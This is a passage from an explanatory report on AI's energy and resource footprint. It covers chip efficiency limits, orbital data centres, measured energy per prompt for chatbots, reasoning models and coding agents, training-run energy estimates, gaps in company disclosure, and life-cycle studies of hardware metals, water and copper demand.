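Estimates of how far today's chips are from this minimum vary widely. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) puts a typical logic gate at about 100,000 times the minimum, while *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a range from 1,000 to a million. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists energies for switching a gate that work out at 35,000 to 35 million times the minimum. *Photons = Tokens* also gives a much larger gap, between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰,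 for the energy a language model uses to produce one token (a word or part of a word). But that gap makes sense only if a computer could produce a token by erasing a few dozen bits or fewer, which nobody knows how to do.

Landauer's minimum also applies only to a computer that runs infinitely slowly. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains that any calculation completed in a finite time must use more energy than this minimum, and that faster calculations use even more.

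### Why silicon stops well short

Ho and colleagues estimated the limit on the energy efficiency of CMOS, the kind of silicon circuit in nearly all processors. They added up the energy it would need if engineers optimised everything for efficiency.

A transistor operating at Landauer's minimum would flip at random, because the jostling of atoms at room temperature carries about as much energy as the signal. Reliable switching takes 10 to 100 times more energy. (The source's figure for the minimum, 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, seems to leave out the ln 2, but this hardly affects the result.) One operation also takes many switches. A bare circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, perhaps 30 of which switch per multiplication, and a practical chip with its control circuits might switch up to 3,000.

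The wires are probably a bigger problem. Every signal has to charge a length of wire, which takes energy that depends on the wire's length, its capacitance (how much charge it holds at a given voltage) and the square of the voltage. Transistors have shrunk for decades, but the capacitance of a centimetre of wire stayed about the same between 2007 and 2022. Sending one bit across a chip takes about four times as much energy as a 16-bit calculation, and fetching one from memory takes over 30 times as much. Lowering the voltage would save a lot of energy, but below about 0.1 volts a transistor's on and off states are hard to distinguish.

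Nobody knows the best achievable value for any of these quantities, so Ho and colleagues gave each a range and drew random combinations of values. Their central estimate is that silicon can improve on Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of the time, by a factor of about 207, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000. Chips can gain up to another factor of 16 by calculating with 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, when this doesn't make the model's answers worse.

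A factor of 207 is just under eight doublings. At the 23-month doubling time that O'Neill and colleagues estimated, chips would reach the full gain in 15 years, or by the late 2030s. At the slower rate that Ho and colleagues cite for graphics chips, one doubling every 2.7 years, this would take until the mid-2040s. If the faster rate has continued since the H100 came out in 2022, about a quarter of the doublings have already happened and the remaining gain is closer to a factor of 50.

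The computing power of installed Nvidia chips doubled much faster than that, every 9.8 months up to 2024. If it kept growing at that pace, the full 207-fold efficiency improvement would postpone a rise in energy use by a little over six years. Even a 100,000-fold improvement, enough to bring a typical gate down to Landauer's minimum, would postpone it by less than 14 years.

These limits don't apply to the number of operations a task needs. Better models get the same result with less arithmetic, which has cut the energy per task far faster than better chips could alone. There must be a minimum number of operations too, but nobody has a convincing estimate of it. Ho and colleagues also exclude several alternatives to ordinary silicon, such as analogue chips, light instead of wires, and designs that calculate inside the memory to avoid moving data.

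The most radical alternative is reversible computing. Landauer's minimum applies to erasing information, which ordinary logic does constantly. An AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one, so the inputs usually can't be worked out from the output. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run backwards, so it has no bit to erase and in principle can use less than Landauer's minimum. A reversible chip would move charge in and out of each transistor gradually and recover most of the energy, which an ordinary chip turns into heat at every switch. The losses shrink only as the switching slows down, so the same amount of work needs more chips. The computer also has to store intermediate results until it can run backwards and clear them. Reversible computing might therefore suit a world short of energy but with plenty of hardware better than one short of metals. Ho and colleagues left reversible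 chips out because such chips would require a substantial redesign.

### Data centres in orbit

Nachtrieb and Smith conclude that if AI's energy use keeps growing, collecting solar power in space is "the obvious next step". Smith is not a neutral judge, because he works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which has applied to launch 51,600 data-centre satellites, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026). But the idea has moved beyond speculation. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites as a computing network called Starmind. The licence requires the first by 2033, according to Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers* (2026), and all million by 2040, according to Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy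 up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026). If each satellite supplied 100 kilowatts, about enough for one rack of AI servers, the full network would supply 100 GW, nearly twice the average combined draw of the world's data centres in 2025.

Orbital data centres are attractive because a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night, is in sunlight almost all the time. It needs few batteries and no grid connection. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) points out that using the power in orbit and sending down only data also avoids the main difficulty with older schemes for solar power from space, which would have beamed megawatts to the ground.

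Computers in space are hard to cool because they can lose heat only by radiation, whereas on Earth air or water carries it away. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, calculates that one megawatt of computing needs about 2,500 square metres of radiator and 5,640 square metres of solar panels, which together would more than cover a football pitch. Hotter radiators can be much smaller, because the heat they emit rises with the fourth power of their temperature. Going from 350 K to 385 K cuts the area by about a third. But 350 K is already 77 °C, and the chips have to be hotter than the radiator for heat to flow into it. Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, gives figures that imply only about 940 square metres of radiator per megawatt, but he assumes radiators at 370 K and ignores the heat they absorb from the Sun and the Earth. *Reduced-Mass Orbital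 AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips in a thin layer behind the solar cells, so that the back of each panel acts as the radiator and can stay at 20 to 30 °C.

All this has to be launched by rocket, so the cost depends heavily on weight. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has talked about 100 kilowatts per tonne, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt. Turyshev estimates 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt, and gets 23 for the panels and radiators alone even with very favourable assumptions. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, an orbital data centre could match the cost of buildings and power equipment on Earth only if building and launching it cost a total of $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. Launch alone on SpaceX's current Falcon 9 costs 3.4 to 13.5 times that. SpaceX's much larger Starship might bring launch down to $200 per kilogram, which is below that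 total but could leave as little as $50 per kilogram to build the satellite.

Free sunlight would save an orbital data centre less money than its launch would cost. By van Berkel's figures, a one-gigawatt data centre on Earth costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build and spends about $0.6 billion a year on energy, or $3 billion over a satellite's five-year life. Launching a gigawatt at Turyshev's weights would cost $7 billion to $12 billion, even at the hoped-for Starship price. The bigger saving would be on land, cooling and electrical equipment, and on years of waiting for a grid connection. However, satellites are hard to repair and their chips are hard to replace. Turyshev considers a case in which 10% of satellites fail each year while chips on Earth improve by 20%, and finds that this nearly doubles the cost of useful computing over five years.

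Orbit also suits inference much better than training. A single satellite could hold a model and answer requests on its own, so van Berkel thinks inference in space could become competitive. Training a leading model is harder because thousands of racks have to keep combining their updates to the same model. On Earth they do this through a dense web of cables and switches. Satellites would pass the data from neighbour to neighbour by laser, through a network with thousands of times less capacity between its two halves. Using a model he admits is crude, van Berkel estimates that training in orbit would cost more than 100 times what it does on the ground, and he thinks even ten years is an optimistic estimate for fixing this. SpaceX told investors in a filing that the timeline for putting 100 GW a year into orbit "may be difficult or impossible to determine".

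If it all worked, orbital computing would largely escape the waste-heat limit, since most of its heat would radiate into space. It would ease the sunlight limit much less, at least in the orbits SpaceX has chosen. These reach up to about 1,000 kilometres, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). A ring around the Earth extending to that height and facing the Sun would catch only a third as much light as the Earth itself. Filling it with solar panels would allow two more years of growth at 15% a year. SpaceX told the FCC (2026) that the network is a first step towards a civilisation that can "harness the Sun's full power". Even the Sun's entire output, more than two billion times what reaches the Earth, would add only about 140 years of growth.

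Satellites in low orbit also use up materials in a way that would trouble a steady-state economist, because they burn up in the atmosphere after about five years and their metals can't be recycled. At Musk's figure of a million tonnes launched each year, the fleet would level off at about 500 GW, and from then on a million tonnes would burn up every year. Van Berkel reports that American government researchers simulated the burning of 10,000 tonnes a year, a hundredth of that amount. In their simulation, the resulting aluminium oxide warmed parts of the upper atmosphere by about 1.5 °C and altered the ozone hole over the poles.

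## Measurements of the energy used to train and run models

Today's chips are far from their physical limits, so for the next few years AI's energy use will depend mostly on which models people run, what they ask for and how fully operators use their machines. Published figures for one short chatbot message range from about 0.1 to 7 watt-hours, partly because models differ in how much energy they use and partly because researchers disagree about which machines to count.

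### Where to put the meter

The simplest method is to read the power sensor built into each GPU. On the cluster that Carl Boettiger monitors, software adds up these readings for each server and assigns the total to whichever model the server is running. The total excludes the power used by the server's CPUs and main memory. A meter on the server's power supply would include those, but not the cooling or the spare machines that operators keep switched on in case requests surge.

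Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the energy used per prompt by Google's Gemini assistant. They identified every model behind the app, including the small ones that sort and check requests, and recorded the power use of the machines running them. They then added the energy used by idle machines and building overheads, and divided the total by the number of prompts. In May 2025, the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours.

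| Energy counted | Watt-hours per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips only, in the most efficient tenth of data centres | 0.10 |
| AI chips only, average of all data centres | 0.14 |
| Adding ordinary processors and memory | 0.20 |
| Adding idle machines | 0.22 |
| Adding cooling and other overheads | 0.24 |

The first row follows the method of a typical benchmark, which measures only the energy used by one busy chip. The full figure is 2.4 times as high. Counting the rest of the equipment raises the figure by a factor of 1.7, and including the less efficient data centres raises it by a further factor of 1.4.

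Even the full figure leaves out training, the user's own device and the internet between the user and Google. It also covers only text.

The median is also calculated in an unusual way. Google's team calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and published the figure for the model that served the middle prompt of the day. They avoided a mean because a few very demanding prompts would distort it. A median is sensible for describing a typical prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts does not give total energy use. Suppose 99 prompts in every 100 use 0.24 watt-hours and the last sets off a long task that uses 150 watt-hours. The median is still 0.24, but the mean is 1.74, about seven times as much.

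Other estimates for ordinary chatbot messages are similar to Google's, although Google had an obvious interest in a low number. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave an average of 0.34 watt-hours for ChatGPT, without explaining what it included. Epoch AI estimated 0.3 watt-hours for a typical query to GPT-4o, a tenth of an older, widely quoted estimate that assumed less efficient hardware and much longer messages. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (Oviedo et al., 2026) modelled large-scale services and found a median of 0.31 watt-hours, with half of its estimates between 0.16 and 0.60. Ostrovsky's 0.6 watt-hours is higher partly because it also covers some of the model's development.

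### Tests on open models

Researchers can download an open model and measure its energy use themselves. In 2025, MIT Technology Review published tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The version with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) used 114 joules per response, or 0.03 watt-hours. The version with 405 billion used 6,706 joules, or 1.9 watt-hours, so energy use rose roughly in line with the model's size. To get these figures, the magazine metered only the GPUs and doubled the result to allow for everything else. Google found a slightly lower factor of 1.7.

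Energy measurements of the same model can differ widely. Elsworth and colleagues compared two benchmarks of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which measured 0.28 and 1.7 watt-hours per prompt. The most likely reason for the difference is that the benchmarks batched requests differently. To produce each token, a GPU has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which takes a lot of energy. Processing dozens of requests in one batch lets them share each fetch, so each request uses less energy. Some benchmarks process one request at a time so that their results are easy to compare, but a commercial service would rarely run that way.

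Oviedo and colleagues found that prominent estimates based on unrealistic conditions like these were 4 to 20 times too high. As a rough check, Google's own median for a Gemini prompt was 0.24 watt-hours, while an outside estimate for a medium-length prompt was 1.6 to 2.2 watt-hours. The outside estimate is cited in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (Bistline and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how companies should account for their use of AI. The two figures do not describe exactly the same prompt, but a gap of seven to nine times is hard to explain by differences in prompt length alone.

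Researchers have to estimate the energy use of closed models indirectly. The Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* does this by matching each closed model to the open models that perform most like it, using measurements from more than 2,400 test runs on open models. Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reports the main result, that the companies' larger models, including Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's Sol, needed on average almost four times the energy of smaller ones like Haiku and Terra. The dashboard gives every model the same number of tokens to process, so it leaves out any extra energy a model uses by writing longer answers.

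### Reasoning, video and agents

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, sometimes at great length, and each extra token requires more calculation. Bistline and colleagues cite tests on open models in which reasoning used about 30 times as much energy as a standard reply on average, and 113 times as much in the worst case. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that long reasoning uses somewhat more than ten times as much. They calculate that total energy use could more than double if only 10% of requests needed long reasoning.

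The IEA estimates in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) that a high-resolution image may take ten times as much energy as a short text reply, and a video hundreds to thousands of times as much. Figures for video are scarce. The website glia.ca (2026) gives about 680 kilowatt-hours per hour of generated video, apparently based on MIT Technology Review's tests. At that rate, a five-second clip would take about 940 watt-hours, nearly 4,000 times as much as Google's median text prompt. The glia.ca figure is more than a year old and is a poor guide to current video services.

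AI agents use more energy than chatbots because one instruction sets off many calls to the model. An agent writing software might read some files, edit one, run a test and try again. The IEA estimated that a medium-sized open model used 0.05 watt-hours for a plain text reply and 50 watt-hours, a thousand times as much, for a task with four to six calls and reasoning switched on, counting only the electricity used by its GPUs. The GPUs may also wait while the agent uses other software. *La IA agéntica promete hacer tareas completas por nosotros* (Parolari, 2026) describes a study from the South Korean university KAIST in which agents used up to 136.5 times as much energy as a chatbot, partly because of this waiting.

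The most detailed account of agents in everyday use is The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), in which the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather logged eight weeks of his own work with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. His 1,138 prompts led to over 14,000 calls to the model and 3.2 billion tokens. He converted the tokens to energy with three published methods and estimated a total of about 170 kilowatt-hours, with a range of 70 to 330. That is about 150 watt-hours per prompt, roughly 600 times Google's median per prompt.

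Hausfather's token counts are exact, but he had to assume the energy per token because Anthropic doesn't publish it. About 96% of the tokens were text the model had already processed and was rereading from saved results at each step. He assumed that rereading a token takes 10% of the energy of processing a new one, which is the ratio of their prices. If the true figure were 1% or 25%, his total would change considerably.

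Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, used a similar method and estimated about 41 watt-hours for a median session, compared with Hausfather's 600. Most of the difference comes from session size, since Couch's median session had 592,000 tokens and Hausfather's had around ten million. Per token, their estimates differ by only about 15%. Hausfather says he probably uses agents far more than the typical user.

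These results fit the IEA's range for demanding tasks, which use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text tasks. They don't show that agents are wasteful, because one prompt to an agent can start work that would take a programmer hours. Energy per prompt is therefore a poor way to compare an agent with a chatbot.

### How fast the energy per task is falling

The energy used by Google's median prompt fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025, faster than the minimum of tenfold a year that the IEA gives for AI tasks in general. Nearly all of the reduction came from better models, which cut energy use by a factor of 23, and busier machines, which cut it by a further factor of 1.4.

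Working backwards gives a figure of about 8 watt-hours for the median prompt in May 2024. That is more than most outside estimates for chatbots at the time, so Google had many easy ways to cut energy use. Google's figure also depends on which model serves the median prompt. If Google moved most users to a smaller model during the year, the change would count as an efficiency gain even if some answers got worse.

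Steady improvements in chips and models explain only part of a tenfold yearly fall in energy per task. The IEA reports that leading AI chips do 30% to 40% more work per watt each year. It also cites research showing that the computing needed to reach a given level of language ability has halved about every eight months, or fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year. That research concerns training, but if running a model improved at the same rate, the two trends together would cut energy per task by a factor of about four a year. The rest would have to come from changes in how companies run their models, such as using bigger batches or saving results for reuse. Some of these gains can happen only once, because a chip already in use nearly all the time cannot be used much more. The tenfold rate could therefore slow considerably even if chips and models kept improving at the same pace.

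Energy per prompt can also fall much more slowly than energy per task. Bistline and colleagues plot third-party estimates for Anthropic's models, which show energy per prompt only halving over about 18 months, from Claude Opus 3 to Sonnet 4.5, while the later model was much more capable. Users took part of the efficiency gain as better answers, and some began to ask for things people would not have tried with the older model.

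### The energy of one training run

Companies rarely publish the energy they use for training, but it is possible to estimate it from the number of operations:

energy = operations ÷ useful operations per second per chip × power per chip

Ostrovsky estimates that training a recent leading model takes about 10²⁶ operations. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, the training would take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or 69 million chip-hours, and use about 97 gigawatt-hours (GWh). With 100,000 chips, it would take 29 days.

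These assumptions fit Nvidia's H100 chip. In theory it can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so 4 × 10¹⁴ is 40% of its peak. It spends most of the remaining time waiting for data. The chip is rated at 0.7 kilowatts, and the calculation doubles this to cover all other power use. If the chips reached only 30% of peak, the run would use about 130 GWh.

Nvidia's Blackwell is a newer chip, which the IEA describes as the current generation. A rack of 72 draws 130 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip, and a 9% allowance for cooling and other overheads brings this to about 2 kilowatts. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak, or 10¹⁵ at 40% of peak. The same training would use about 55 GWh on these chips. Using 8-bit numbers for most of the work could roughly halve that again, as long as this didn't make the model worse.

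Real training runs seem to be of a similar size. Bistline and colleagues cite Meta's figure of 11,390 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for training Llama 3.3, which would correspond to about 33 GWh at the average carbon intensity of American electricity. Ostrovsky says the final training of xAI's Grok 4 used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans does in a year. That would be about 50 GWh if "energy" means only electricity, and around 300 GWh if it means all the energy they use.

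A 97 GWh training run uses as much electricity as about 9,000 American homes do in a year. That is 0.02% of the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025, or less than two hours of their consumption.

For many models, even 97 GWh may be too high. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, discloses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were among the most capable anywhere. Kaplan adds that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic later clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and engineers reward its successes. The largest models may still have used more, because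 the disclosure covers only most of the 2026 releases.

Reinforcement learning also makes the energy harder to calculate. The model spends much of this stage generating text, and chips usually reach a smaller share of their peak speed when generating text than when processing existing text. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations, many of them for reinforcement learning, could therefore use more than 97 GWh on the same chips.

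### Research, training and inference

The final training run uses a small part of the energy that goes into developing a model. Epoch AI compared spending at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final runs took a minority of the compute budget for research and development at all three. Ostrovsky puts the share below 25% at each company. If energy use is proportional to spending, a model whose final run used 97 GWh would take at least 390 GWh to develop. That is less than 0.1% of what data centres use in a year, although several companies develop more than one such model a year.

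How the energy used for training compares with that used for inference depends on how many people use the model. In mid-2025 ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At OpenAI's average of 0.34 watt-hours per prompt, inference would match a 97 GWh training run in just under four months, and 390 GWh of development in about 15. A model that few people use, or that its developer replaces after six months, may use less energy for inference than it took to create.

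Anthropic still spent more of its compute budget on development than on inference in 2025, according to estimates by Epoch AI. Drawing on press reports, Epoch AI puts the company's total expenses that year at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. Awesome Capital (2026) reproduces Epoch AI's estimate that all of Anthropic's compute cost $6.8 billion, so about 60% of compute spending went to development and 40% to inference. The balance may already have shifted toward inference, since Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year.

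By contrast, the IEA says AI's energy use has shifted "decisively from training to inference". Both could be true, because the best-known AI developers use only a small part of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI's share was a tenth or a little more at the end of 2025. Much of the rest belongs to companies that run AI inside other products, such as search and recommendations, and they may do much less training. The Anthropic figures are based on reported spending, but a dollar spent on compute doesn't always buy the same amount of electricity.

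The two categories also overlap. A company can use a large model to generate examples for training a smaller one, a method called distillation. Generating the examples is inference, but its purpose is training. Bistline and colleagues would count the electricity used to generate the examples towards the small model, and the energy used to train the large model would still count towards the large model. Another company could reasonably count the energy differently and report a different split between training and inference for the same work.

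### What companies do not disclose

Heatmap News reports that no AI company has published a comparison of its models' energy use. Google published its energy per prompt without the mean or the number of prompts, and OpenAI gave a mean without a method. Anthropic has published no figure per prompt or per token. Outsiders also don't know how many tokens a model will process before its developer retires it, a number they need to spread the training energy over its users. In an example by Bistline and colleagues, training accounts for 32% to 56% of a business customer's AI emissions, depending only on this number.

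The same customer spends $100,000 a year on a leading model. The estimate based on that spending alone is 13.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Counting the customer's tokens lowers it to between 3.7 and 5.4 tonnes, and the kind of data only the provider has would lower it to between 3.2 and 4.5 tonnes. More detailed data could instead raise the estimate for a customer with cheaper AI or dirtier electricity.

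Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy, because rivals could use a company's batch sizes and the workload of each chip to work out its costs. Bistline and colleagues argue that openness would benefit the companies, since measured figures have usually been lower than outsiders' estimates. But companies with good results have more reason to publish them, so the figures available now may be better than the industry's average. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI developers regularly publish how they divide their compute, and included a snapshot of Anthropic's own division. Such figures would help to separate research from inference, but converting the shares into electricity would also require each company's total use.

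All this makes it very hard to calculate a total from energy per prompt. The IEA multiplied 10 billion queries a day, about four times ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, by a generous 1 watt-hour each and got about 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres use. None of the companies that publish energy per query has said how it expects to divide its future capacity between chat, training, video, agents and other uses. The IEA bases its own total on the number of servers that manufacturers ship. It therefore doesn't have to guess how many prompts people send, but it can't tell from shipments what the servers are doing.

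## Life-cycle studies of metals, water and hardware

Life-cycle assessment counts the environmental effects of mining the copper for a data centre's hardware, making the chips, transporting them overseas (probably by air) and disposing of them a few years later, as well as those of the electricity the servers use. Life-cycle studies of AI hardware agree fairly well about carbon emissions, but much less about metals and water.

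### How the method works

*More than Carbon* (Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2025) assessed the environmental impact of training GPT-4. For the study, the researchers took apart an Nvidia A100, the type of graphics card used in the training.

The boundary of a life-cycle study determines what it counts. A cradle-to-gate boundary runs from the mine to the factory gate, and a cradle-to-grave boundary adds transport, use and disposal. This study used a cradle-to-grave boundary, but only for the graphics cards. It left out the rest of the server, the network and the cooling, so its method gives about 23 GWh of electricity for the training, roughly half the IEA's estimate of 42 GWh.

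Next they listed the materials and energy that go into a card and the emissions that result. They ground up its parts, dissolved them in acid and measured the elements. They couldn't measure what a chip factory uses, so they took those figures from commercial databases.

A card normally outlives a single training run, so they then had to allocate part of its impact to GPT-4:

impact per hour in use = impact of the card over its life ÷ (hours in its life × share of hours in use)

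The study assumes that each card runs continuously for three years, or 26,280 hours. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 57 million card-hours, equivalent to the full lifetimes of about 2,170 cards, although some 25,000 were running at once.

Finally, they converted the inventory into 16 impact categories, each with its own unit. The unit for climate is the kilogram of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO₂e). For metals and minerals it is the kilogram of antimony equivalent, which weights each material by how scarce it is compared with antimony.

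Running the cards caused 96.8% of the climate impact of training GPT-4 and 85.8% of the water use. Manufacturing them caused 71.2% of the depletion of metals and minerals, 81.4% of the nutrient pollution in fresh water and 94.5% of the cancer-related toxicity. Whether running or manufacturing the cards appears to matter more therefore depends on which impact is measured.

The boundary can change these shares a great deal. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) uses the same 57 million card-hours but puts the embodied share of GPT-4's carbon at 20%, and of its metal depletion at nearly 100%. One likely reason is that this estimate covers whole servers. A wider boundary can put most of the impact outside the data centre. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (Tubaro, 2025) describes an assessment by Berthelot and colleagues that included users' devices.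 A year of the AI service they studied needed as much metal and mineral as making 5,659 smartphones, almost all of it for user equipment and web servers.

### What happens when the electricity gets cleaner

Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, assessed five generations of Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). The researchers all worked for Google, so they had access to manufacturing data that outsiders never see and can't check. Their unit of analysis was one AI computer, meaning a set of TPUs and the server that controls them, over a six-year life. They included cooling and a share of the building but left out racks and network equipment. They measured the power drawn by machines in daily use across Google's data centres, whereas Falk and colleagues had assumed that every card ran at its full rated power.

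The newest chip, the TPU v6e, had embodied emissions of 692 kilograms of CO₂e. The emissions from running it depended on how the researchers counted Google's purchases of carbon-free electricity.

| Electricity for one TPU v6e | Emissions from six years of use (kg CO₂e) | Embodied share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Average mix of the local grids | 5,759 | 11% |
| Counting clean power that matches use hour by hour (2023) | 3,305 | 17% |
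| Counting clean power that matches use over a whole year (2023) | 2,141 | 24% |
| 90% clean power at every site, hour by hour (hypothetical) | 509 | 58% |

The embodied emissions are the same in every row, so their share rises only because the emissions from electricity fall. If the chip factories also ran on 90% clean power, the embodied share would drop back to about half, but most of the factories are in Asian countries whose grids are still far below 90% clean.

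Clean electricity also weakens the case for replacing chips early. Suppose a new chip does the same work on half the electricity, and making it and its share of the server emits 583 kilograms (the 692 kilograms minus the building's share). With average grid power, the electricity savings would offset those emissions in about 15 months. With 90% clean power, that would take nearly 14 years, longer than the operator would keep the chip.

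The embodied share also depends on how long the chips are assumed to last. If Google kept its chips for three years instead of six, the share would rise from 11% to about 18% on average grid power, and from 58% to about 71% with 90% clean power.

Each new generation of chips emits less per calculation but more in manufacturing. Total emissions per calculation fell by two-thirds from the TPU v4i of 2020 to the v6e of 2024, while manufacturing emissions per chip rose by a factor of 1.8, largely because the chips were bigger and had more memory. In *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026) found that manufacturing emissions also rose at Nvidia, from about 50 kilograms for a professional card in 2013 to about 200 for recent models. They estimate 225 kilograms for an H100, which is close by the standards of this field to the 164 kilograms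 each from Nvidia's own study of a board with eight H100s.

Sales have grown much faster than emissions per card. Nvidia sold around 200,000 AI cards in the first quarter of 2022 and more than a million a quarter by the end of 2024. Morand and colleagues estimate that making the cards Nvidia sold in the year to September 2024 emitted 698,000 tonnes of CO₂e, with a range of 430,000 to 1.07 million. They compare this to what a city the size of Copenhagen could emit in a year if everyone kept within the planet's limits. At Google's average grid mix, the 485 TWh of electricity that data centres used in 2025 would produce about 180 million tonnes, more than 250 times as much as making the cards.

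### Mistral's study of a whole model

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) presents one of the few assessments of a commercial language model. It gives the total impact of the model, Large 2, up to January 2025, and the impact of one 400-token reply, about a page of text. Mistral AI, a French company, did the assessment with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's environment agency, and two other consultancies reviewed the results.

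| Impact | Large 2, total to January 2025 | One reply of 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases (CO₂e) | 20,400 tonnes | 1.14 grams |
| Water consumed | 281,000 cubic metres | 45 millilitres |
| Metals and minerals (antimony equivalent) | 660 kilograms | 0.16 milligrams |

Both sets of figures include making the servers, but the per-reply figures exclude users' devices. Mistral AI calls the total the footprint of training but also says it covers 18 months of use, so outsiders can't separate the two. Running the machines for training and replies caused 85.5% of the greenhouse gas emissions and 91% of the water consumption, so making the hardware caused at most 14.5% of the emissions and 9% of the water consumption.

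Mistral's figure for metals is surprisingly high. Falk's team allocated 2,170 cards to GPT-4, and Morand and colleagues list an A100 at 0.006 kilograms of antimony equivalent, so making those cards would account for about 13 kilograms. The metals used to supply the electricity bring the total for training GPT-4 to about 18 kilograms. Mistral's figure for Large 2 is more than 35 times that, even though Large 2 is probably a much smaller model. Mistral counted more equipment and perhaps 18 months of use, but it also had to approximate the impact of making GPUs because it had no reliable inventory.

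The weights may differ too. Mistral AI quotes weights that count a kilogram of gold about 15 million times as much as a kilogram of copper. With those weights, the gold in an A100 would contribute about 450 times as much to metal depletion as the copper, yet Falk and colleagues attribute most of the card's metal depletion to copper. When they replaced standard database values with their own measurements, their estimate of metal depletion rose by a third, while total impacts rose by an average of only 4%. Totals in antimony equivalent are useful for comparing parts within one study, but I wouldn't use them to rank companies, including for purchasing decisions.

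### Running out of copper, or of suppliers

In *From FLOPs to Footprints*, Falk, Corrêa and colleagues (2025) report that an Nvidia A100 GPU contains 32 elements. The card weighs about 1.5 kilograms, including 1.37 kilograms of copper, nearly all in the heatsink, and 0.04 grams of gold. The researchers calculate that training GPT-4 used up between 1,174 and 8,800 cards, depending on how long cards last and how close they come to their top speed. In a middle case, they estimate that this meant mining and eventually throwing away 7 tonnes of toxic material. About 99% of that is copper, which they count as toxic. Copper mining poisons rivers and soil, but the copper in a heatsink is about as dangerous as the copper in a pipe.

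Small models need very little metal. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) applied the same method to a family of Portuguese language models and found that ten training runs used up 0.307 kilograms of copper, less than a quarter of what one card contains.

Most of a data centre's copper is in its cables and electrical equipment. A million cards a quarter, each with as much copper as an A100, would contain about 5,500 tonnes a year. The IEA expects data centres to need around 512,000 tonnes in 2030, as The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030* reports, along with these shares:

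| Material | Data centres' demand in 2030, as a share of world demand in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Copper | 2% |
| Silicon | 2% |
| Rare earths | 3% |
| Gallium | 11% |

The copper figure is near the top of the range of 250,000 to 550,000 tonnes given in The Deep Dive's *IEA Warns Copper Supply to Face 30% Deficit by 2035*.

Electric cars and solar panels each need more copper than that. By the IEA's 2021 figures, an electric car contains about 53 kilograms and a megawatt of solar panels about 2.8 tonnes. At those rates, the roughly 17 million electric cars sold in 2024 would have needed about 0.9 million tonnes. New solar panels totalling 500 GW, somewhat less than the world now installs in a year, would need about 1.4 million tonnes. China's grid expansion raised copper demand more than anything else over two recent years, according to the IEA's analysis in Breakthrough Energy's *Global copper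 supplies won’t keep up with demand*.

Data centres account for some of the copper used in solar panels and grids. They draw 55 GW on average. Supplying that from solar panels that produce an average of 15% of their rated power would take about 370 GW of panels, containing about a million tonnes of copper. The panels would last for decades, but using clean electricity to reduce AI's carbon emissions still requires more mining.

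Copper is getting harder to mine, though the world is not about to run out of it. Ore grades have fallen by 40% since 1991, as The Deep Dive reports, so miners have to dig up and crush more rock for each tonne. The IEA estimates that existing and announced mines would leave supply about 25% short of what the world needs in 2035, down from 30% in its estimate a year earlier. A forecast gap like this usually leads to higher prices, new mines, more recycling and a switch to aluminium where possible. Data centres could easily pay the higher prices, but grid companies and households would find it harder. At $10,000 a tonne, all the copper data centres need in 2030 would cost about $5 billion, a small fraction of the cost of a single one-gigawatt site.

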